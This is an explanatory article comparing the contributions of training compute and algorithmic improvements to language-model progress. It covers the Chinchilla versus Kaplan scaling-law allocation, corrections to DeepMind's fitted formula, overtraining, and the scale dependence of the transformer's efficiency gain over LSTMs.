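Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a range of 5 to 40 percent for algorithms and 60 to 95 percent for scale. The top of the range for algorithms comes from the comparison between the 2012 recurrent network and the 2016 LSTM, which is not in this table. The preprint puts the algorithms' share in that comparison at about 41 percent, and the NeurIPS version puts it at 44 percent. For the pairs that end in GPT-2, GPT-3 or Gopher, the algorithms' share ranges from 5 to 33 percent.

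The figures are low partly because the models came out so close together. The 2018 transformer was released less than five months before GPT-2, which used about 42 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. The fitted formula counts less than five months of progress in methods and a 42-fold increase in scale, so it inevitably attributes nearly all of the improvement to scale.

The Shapley values also describe perplexities that the formula predicts, not the models' measured scores. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues say the values are for illustration only, since they come from a single best fit and don't account for its uncertainty. For the improvement between the 2012 network and GPT-2, correcting the data raised the share credited to methods from 25 to 33 percent, which gives some idea of how unstable the values are. Still, scale gets more than half of the credit in every comparison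 in both versions.

Methods generally accounted for a smaller share of the gains in comparisons between more recent models. Ho and colleagues considered whether innovation had slowed, perhaps because the transformer had been an unusually large advance. They found a simpler explanation more convincing, because their fitted rate of progress did not clearly fall after 2018. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the study's two lead authors, told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory that methods had probably kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster.

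### The growth of physical compute

On the chart, physical compute rises sharply around 2018 and 2019, then returns to its earlier growth rate. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, GPT-2 used about 100 times as much eight months later, and GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 by May 2020. At the long-run average of 4.4-fold a year, compute would have grown only 19-fold in those two years.

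Most of this rise was language models catching up with the compute already used elsewhere in AI. Google's translation system GNMT had used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 2016, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when their compute reached that of the largest AI models of any kind.

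For the largest AI models of all kinds, the same analysis found that growth in training compute instead slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. One possible reason is that early experiments used far less compute than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

The slowdown also depends on how analysts treat two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the compute for both below 10^21 FLOP in its table of notable models, but above 10^23 in its list of large-scale models. The estimates may differ because of whether they count the simulated games that generated the training data, which took most of the compute.

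The trend of 4- to 5-fold growth a year has held up well since GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI calculated that this growth would lead to 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation for July 2025 gives 4 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4, released that month, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

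Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the latest growth rate for compute used by the largest language models, which is 5-fold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. GPT-2, Turing-NLG and Chinchilla fit this pace closely, although GPT-2 predates 2020. From GPT-2 to Chinchilla, physical compute grew by a factor of about 5.4 a year on the central estimates.

Whether physical compute still contributes more than methods to growth in effective compute depends on how fast each is growing. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy who was not involved in the study, told MIT CSAIL that compute would remain the larger contributor as long as it grew at least 4-fold a year. A doubling time of 8.4 months means that methods improve 2.7-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it then accounts for 62 percent of the growth in effective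 compute. Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that methods improve about 10-fold a year, including improvements made after the main training. With the same 5-fold growth in compute, compute's share would then be 41 percent.

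## Why Chinchilla outperformed OPT-175B on similar computing

The date-based scale gives OPT-175B slightly more credit for its methods than it gives Chinchilla, even though OPT-175B used an older approach to balancing model size and training data. Meta trained it on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. This difference probably explains a good part of Chinchilla's lead.

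### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. With the 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP that the formula gives for OPT-175B, Meta could have trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, 70 billion on 750 billion, or 35 billion on 1.5 trillion. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to benefit from so much text, and one that is too large stops training when more training would still lower its loss substantially.

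Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss levels off, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with 100 times the compute would use 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, both would grow about tenfold.

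The Kaplan allocation was influential. GPT-3, Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### Three ways of finding the best allocation

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways.

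In one method, Hoffmann et al. trained models of several sizes, each for four different lengths spanning a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then noted the size of the model with the lowest loss.

In another method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, then plotted final loss against the number of parameters. For each budget, the points formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley gave the best model size.

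Finally, they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of runs and calculated the best allocation from the fitted constants.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The three methods share many of the same training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be. But Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their rule directly against the Kaplan rule at 10^21 FLOP. They trained a model of about 4.7 billion parameters based on the Kaplan rule and one of about 2.8 billion based on their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

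"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates that, to make the best use of compute, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Meta used for OPT-175B. That would also take more than ten times the compute. With Meta's compute budget, the model should have been much smaller.

### The test against Gopher

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the top of that range for Chinchilla, partly because a larger model needed less training text. The table compares the scores of Chinchilla and OPT-175B, in percent, and includes GPT-3, which matches OPT-175B in parameters and training tokens.

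| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, after 64 examples) | 29.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
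| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (common sense about objects) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Although Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also had a lower loss on every part of *The Pile*, a large collection of text from many sources.

Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher comes from changes other than how compute was divided between model size and training data. DeepMind also replaced the Adam optimiser with an improved version, AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed how it split text into tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the new optimiser and the more precise copy on a model with 680 million parameters, the loss was clearly lower. It is hard to tell how much of Chinchilla's lead comes from these changes, because there are only two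 comparable runs at this scale.

GPT-3 is a reasonable stand-in for OPT-175B, which has no published scores on several of these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks without worked examples and did worse on a few others. They also remark that Chinchilla performed about as well as its number of parameters would suggest, which would mean the extra text had not helped much. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where Chinchilla, with 40 percent of GPT-3's parameters, beats it on every test they share. The remark makes more sense for tests like PIQA and HellaSwag, on which Chinchilla leads by less than two points. Its lead is much larger on MMLU and Natural Questions, which depend on factual knowledge.

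### A worked example

The formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much compute OPT-175B's allocation wasted. With the published constants, it is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The calculations in this example are not in either paper. They treat OPT-175B as if Meta had used DeepMind's data and methods, so they measure only the effect of allocation.

| Model | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Predicted total loss |
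|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

For OPT-175B, limited text accounts for four times as much loss as limited parameters. Doubling either would double the compute, but doubling the parameters would lower the predicted loss by only 0.013, compared with 0.044 for doubling the text. Gopher has the same problem, with 60 percent more parameters than OPT-175B but a predicted loss only 0.01 lower.

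To find the cheapest way of reaching OPT-175B's loss, we need the values of N and D that give a loss of 2.00 with the smallest product. At that point, moving a little compute from parameters to text, or the other way, makes no difference to the loss, so:

0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28

The removable loss is 2.002 − 1.69 = 0.312. The equation divides it into 0.141 from limited parameters and 0.171 from limited text. Solving for N and D gives 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens, so the compute is:

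C = 6 × 15 billion × 1.18 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a third of the 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP used for OPT-175B. If Meta had instead processed only 180 billion tokens, the size of its corpus, the predicted loss would be 2.04 and the compute 1.89 × 10^23 FLOP. A well-allocated run could reach that loss with 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP, so Meta would still have used 3.8 times as much compute as needed.

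The same method can separate the effects of compute and allocation on Chinchilla's lead over OPT-175B. A well-allocated run would need 4.7 times as much compute to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss as to reach OPT-175B's. Chinchilla used 1.9 times as much compute, measured by 6ND, and its better allocation accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

Turing-NLG, which trained on about nine tokens per parameter, was much better balanced than OPT-175B. By the published formula, it used only about a third more compute than necessary. Better allocation therefore gave Chinchilla little advantage over Turing-NLG, but a large one over OPT-175B. GPT-2 is harder to judge because the formula assumes fresh text. It may have processed 280 tokens per parameter, but most of them were repeats.

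### Errors in the published formula

The run that uses the least compute in this example has 79 tokens per parameter, about four times Chinchilla's ratio, which suggests a problem with the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the fitted formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, whereas DeepMind's other two methods give about 20.

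They traced part of the error to rounding. DeepMind's paper gives the exponent for text as 0.28, but its source file has 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, this difference inflates the loss from limited text by about 13 percent. The rest came from the fitting procedure. DeepMind's software averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them, and the result was so small that the procedure stopped too early.

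Stopping early also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's own training. The correction supports Chinchilla's allocation but makes OPT-175B look less wasteful of compute. The next table repeats the worked example with each set of constants. Each entry is OPT-175B's compute divided by the compute that a well-allocated run would need for the same predicted loss.

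| Constants | With 300 billion tokens | With 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Original, unrounded | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Refitted | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The refitted values are probably the best, because they fit DeepMind's runs better and agree with the other two methods. They imply that Meta could have reached OPT-175B's loss with about 60 percent of the compute it used. They also change the explanation of Chinchilla's lead, since reaching its predicted loss now takes 3.1 times as much well-allocated compute as reaching OPT-175B's. That ratio is the product of a factor of 1.9 from using more compute and a factor of only 1.6 from allocating it better.

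The refit is also uncertain because it relies on losses read from the colours of a chart, and neither formula was tested on models as large as OPT-175B. The basic result is more secure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as reproduced and robust to sizable changes in the data. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

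### Why the gain grows with compute

Ho and colleagues estimate that switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla allocation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a 3.7-fold reduction for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute it gives for a typical notable model of 2023.

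The gain depends on scale because the two rules diverge as compute grows. The Chinchilla rule keeps the number of tokens per parameter about the same, while under the Kaplan rule it falls as C^−0.46, so a run with 100 times the compute has only about an eighth as many tokens per parameter. A growing share of the model's removable loss under the Kaplan rule therefore comes from limited text, and extra parameters do little to reduce that share.

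*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the published constants and the Kaplan rule to derive a formula for the gain at any level of compute. By this formula, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules agree at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the gain is larger above and below that point. A mistake in the Kaplan rule would therefore have been hard to notice in small experiments.

At OPT-175B's compute, the formula gives a gain of about 11, far more than the threefold waste in the worked example, because Meta did not follow the Kaplan rule literally. Under that rule, the model would have had about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion training tokens. PaLM was also less extreme than the rule. The published constants give a gain of 3.6 for PaLM's actual size and 780 billion training tokens, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

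Errors in the published constants also affect estimates of this kind. With the refitted constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP falls from 3.7-fold to about 2.4-fold. The gain still grows with compute, but it is a fairly modest part of the total progress in methods since 2014.

### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, covering about 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and took losses from partway through training. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were higher than those of a run planned to end there, which would make short runs look worse than they were.

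Two later studies found that the learning-rate schedule explained little of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to Kaplan's parameter count, which left out the embedding table. That table can hold most of a very small model's parameters. When they used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, but counted parameters as Kaplan had, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

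They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embedding parameters gave 0.74. Switching from one learning-rate schedule per model to several changed the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original result and then corrected one problem at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. The table shows the results on one of two datasets. The other gave similar figures.

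| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuned settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues adjusted their published exponent for the effect of batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.)

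The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the study and 90 percent for the smallest. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. In the original setup it lasted for 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the entire best run for some small models. These models needed extra text to get past the warmup, so small runs appeared to need more tokens than they did. The best number of tokens therefore seemed to rise very slowly as compute grew, and most of the extra compute seemed best used to add parameters.

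Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as DeepMind's explanation called for, moved the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues then reached 0.50 without any learning-rate decay. These experiments are strong evidence that the error did not come mainly from using losses from early in training, although *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives that explanation.

Chinchilla's gain therefore came from correcting a measurement and required no new kind of network. DeepMind published the correction more than two months after Meta finished training OPT-175B, so the date-based scale counts an improvement for OPT-175B that came too late for its training run.

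The same problems affect conversions between loss and compute. Pearce and Song show that the small exponents relating loss to compute in the 2020 study result from the same counting method, the use of small models, and a formula with no term for unavoidable loss. With the exponent of 0.050, doubling compute lowers loss by 3.4 percent, compared with only about 0.9 percent under the refitted formula for a run like Chinchilla's.

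### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

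The Chinchilla rule minimises only the cost of training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running the model and concluded that developers who expect about a billion requests can save money overall by training smaller models on more text than the rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

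Some newer uses strengthen the case for small models. A model can give better answers if it attempts the same question many times, but this multiplies the compute needed to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that training past the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters is the better use of compute when a developer plans for repeated attempts.

Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP in training by the 6ND estimate, more than Chinchilla. According to the refitted formula, a well-allocated model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same predicted loss with less than a fifth of that compute. But at two operations per parameter, Llama 3 8B uses about 52 billion fewer FLOP than the larger model for every token it processes. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a widely used model.

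These figures are rough because the ratio is far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments. With the published constants, the estimate of extra training compute falls from more than fivefold to twofold. Sardana and colleagues also found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overstate the benefit of more text at extreme ratios.

Anyone who compares models only by training compute and loss will count overtraining as inefficiency. By the refitted formula, Llama 3 8B's methods would appear more than five times worse than those of a well-allocated model with the same loss, even if both models used identical data and software. Comparing results across years would then understate progress, because overtraining became common only after Chinchilla. Unlike a single figure for training compute, a formula with separate terms for parameters and training text, like the one Ho and colleagues used, can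 account for much of the difference.

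## Why efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run

Better allocation saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The savings from switching to transformers from LSTMs, the main type of recurrent network before 2017, seem to grow much more with the size of the run. If so, because all four models from GPT-2 to Chinchilla are transformers, some of the progress between them on the date-based scale may come from running an existing design at a larger size.

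### Parallel and diverging lines

Anson Ho explains the idea with two lines on a chart in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A version of the chart that uses loss has training compute on the horizontal axis and removable loss (the loss above what even an ideal predictor would have) on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each training method appears as a roughly straight, downward-sloping line. The horizontal distance between the two lines at a given loss represents the compute-equivalent gain, because equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios.

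If the lines are parallel, the distance between them is the same everywhere, so a single multiplier describes the new method's efficiency gain at any size. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and the older method is better below the point where the lines cross.

The formula for each line is L − E = A / C^α, where L − E is the removable loss, A is a constant and α sets the slope. If we set the removable losses of the two methods equal and solve for the ratio of their compute, we get:

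gain = k × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

Here C is the new method's compute and k is a constant. When the two exponents are equal, the power is zero, so the gain does not depend on C.

### Replacing one component at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured these slopes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training very small language models on C4, a collection of web pages. The final experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips.

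The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it matters. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. For each older component, they tried several learning rates and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve. This loss is equivalent to a perplexity of 200, which means the models predict text badly.

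| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding (information about word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Position of normalisation (rescaling of internal values) | After each layer's main step to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | Layer normalisation to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Older schedules to cosine | Under 1.05 |
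| Optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with a predicted 21.7 times. They attribute these gaps to the way the parts of each design suit one another. In their analogy, a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

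The size of this overlap is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual training curves gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hardly any overlap when they added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster way of calculating attention to a GPT-2-style model with about 50 million parameters. The combined gain was 3.48, compared with 3.65 from multiplying the separate gains.

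### From tiny models to 10^22 FLOP

To measure the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used 40 tokens per parameter so that no run stopped too early, and chose learning rates separately for each type of network. The largest of these models has less than a quarter as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

| Network | Exponent α | Increase in compute needed to halve removable loss |
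|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |

The last column follows from the exponents, since halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows 18-fold each time the removable loss halves. Because 0.093/0.067 is 1.39, the advantage grows with the transformer's compute C as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C.

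The two transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements between them as independent of scale. But even a difference of 0.004 between the exponents would double the efficiency gain as training compute grows by a factor of ten million.

Extending the lines to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. The remaining factor of about 9.5 is close to the product of three smaller gains: 3.7 from correcting the Kaplan allocation to the Chinchilla one, about 1.3 from the other components, and 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The factor of 2 comes from other papers, because such designs are hard to test at small sizes.

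These numbers come from the latest version of the paper, which dates from August 2026 or later. Essays from early 2026 quote an earlier version, with totals of 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold by 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain by 2023, which is about three times the earlier total for that year and 6.5 times the latest one. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could explain the difference, since the experiments did not test them.

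By the 6ND formula, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, so the LSTM line has to be extrapolated over five more powers of ten. Over the losses that both kinds of network reached, the fitted lines imply that the transformer's advantage only about doubles. The earlier version reports a 26-fold advantage at a loss of 4.4, but even that figure appears to be an extrapolation, because the LSTM line reaches that loss at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, several times more than any LSTM run used.

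Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the slopes by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. If the altered line still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also tried changing the exponent while keeping the constant A fixed, which gives a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. This second range overstates the uncertainty because the altered lines no longer match the measured losses.

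The statistical error in the LSTM exponent is only about 0.001, far less than the 0.0065 in this test, so tuning is a bigger concern. A recommended LSTM setting called dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without it. By the fitted exponent, that difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the whole measured gap between LSTMs and modern transformers. The final experiments did not use dropout, but researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. If a better training recipe helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the slopes would be closer together.

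The experiments could also understate the advantage of transformers over recurrent networks. They used sequences of only 128 tokens, and transformers may be better at using long contexts.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds scale dependence plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic, and adds that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale. Earlier results are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models that also found a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs, but another study, which included a hybrid of the two designs, found little difference between architectures. There is a good case that the advantage grows with scale, but the factor of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

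### Other estimates of the transformer's contribution

Published estimates of how much the transformer improved efficiency differ by a factor of about 50, partly because they apply to different amounts of compute.

| Source | Gain | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9 (including later refinements) | About 10^15 | Direct experiment |
| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | About 7 × 10^17 | Two translation models |
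| Sanderson and colleagues | 20–50 | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | Published translation results |
| Ho and colleagues | 6.6 | 10^22 | Statistical fit |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | About 10^22 | Extrapolation |
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 10^25 | Statistical fit |

Sanderson and colleagues took their figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The base transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier translation system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and roughly matched a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. But the system it matched was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Training several models to get a slightly better score uses compute inefficiently, so the comparison overstates the transformer's advantage.

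The estimate from Ho and colleagues hardly changes between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, but this is not evidence against scale dependence. Their formula gives every transformer the same proportional reduction in loss, which prevents the estimated gain from growing much with compute. The fit also includes a yearly trend, which may include part of the transformer's contribution.

They tested a formula with separate exponents for transformers and other networks. It predicted held-out models slightly less well than their preferred formula, with an average squared error of 0.050 instead of 0.049. They also tried letting the exponents change over time alongside the ordinary yearly trend. That version predicted about as well as the preferred one, and the ordinary trend still accounted for most of the progress. These results are weak evidence against a large difference in slopes, because few developers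 trained a very large LSTM and the models in the dataset differ in many other ways.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether gains depend on compute, using two GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They expected layer normalisation and rotary encoding to help equally at both sizes, and two changes to the attention mechanism to help more at the larger size.

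| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers concluded that the results supported their classification, but the supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit in the larger model. A gain that shrinks with size also depends on scale. The two attention changes went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, so neither helped at either size. A commenter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the experiments provide no evidence about whether gains depend on compute. That is a little harsh, but two sizes that differ by a factor of about two are not enough to establish a trend.

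### The choice of reference method

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows every year at the historical rate. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to improve by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The measured rate is zero when the reference is a dense transformer, in which every token uses the whole network, because the advantage over it is always a factor of 2.

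Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. (The 63 percent appears in the paper's earlier version. The latest exponents, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, give about 75 percent.)

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The LSTM comparison measures how much extra compute someone using the old design would need to keep up, while the comparison with dense transformers measures how much a developer who already uses them would gain by switching. A fast rate in the LSTM comparison does not mean that developers are finding better methods.

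The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, Turing-NLG, Chinchilla and OPT-175B. All four are dense transformers, but the effective-compute scale starts in 2014, before transformers existed. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows as C^0.39, each model's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises with its compute, even if its methods are no better than GPT-2's. The next table compares this effect with the improvement in methods that the date-based scale assigns to each model. The comparison is a rough calculation from the published exponents and is not in the paper.

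| Comparison | Growth in physical compute | Date-based gain from methods | Gain from larger runs alone, relative to LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | 5.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-2 to Chinchilla | 200-fold | 22-fold | 7.8-fold |
| GPT-2 to OPT-175B | 105-fold | 24-fold | 6.1-fold |

For Chinchilla, 200^0.39 is about 7.8. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs could account for about two-thirds of the apparent progress in methods from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG or Chinchilla, and 57 percent of it from GPT-2 to OPT-175B. For Chinchilla, a factor of 2.8 would remain for everything developers changed in those three years, including how they allocated compute. That is one doubling every 25 months instead of every 8.4.

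The 7.8-fold gain is highly uncertain. It becomes 4-fold if the gap between the exponents is 25 percent smaller and 17-fold if the gap is 25 percent larger, which would be 45 and 92 percent of the apparent progress, respectively. The calculation also assumes that slopes measured on tiny models remain valid up to nearly 10^24 FLOP.

If we use GPT-2's own methods as the reference, a larger training run doesn't increase the measured gain. Chinchilla's gain then includes only better allocation, better data and DeepMind's other improvements. This comparison is more useful for measuring how much transformer training improved between 2019 and 2022. The LSTM reference is appropriate for expressing effective compute in 2014 FLOP, as long as readers don't take its growth as evidence of continual new inventions.

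### Whether the eight-month figure is an artefact

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured progress. The essay relies on the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models.

Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 compute levels as at 2018 levels. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. According to Byrnes, the statistical method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, or about 39 percent a year, even though no algorithm had improved.

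Byrnes accepts that the transformer made a huge difference and that the Chinchilla correction mattered, but guesses that other improvements in learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes treats better data, longer context windows and faster software as separate kinds of progress.

One commenter on the essay doubts that the statistical method would make this mistake, because the dataset includes many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If a later transformer did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the fit should show no progress between them.

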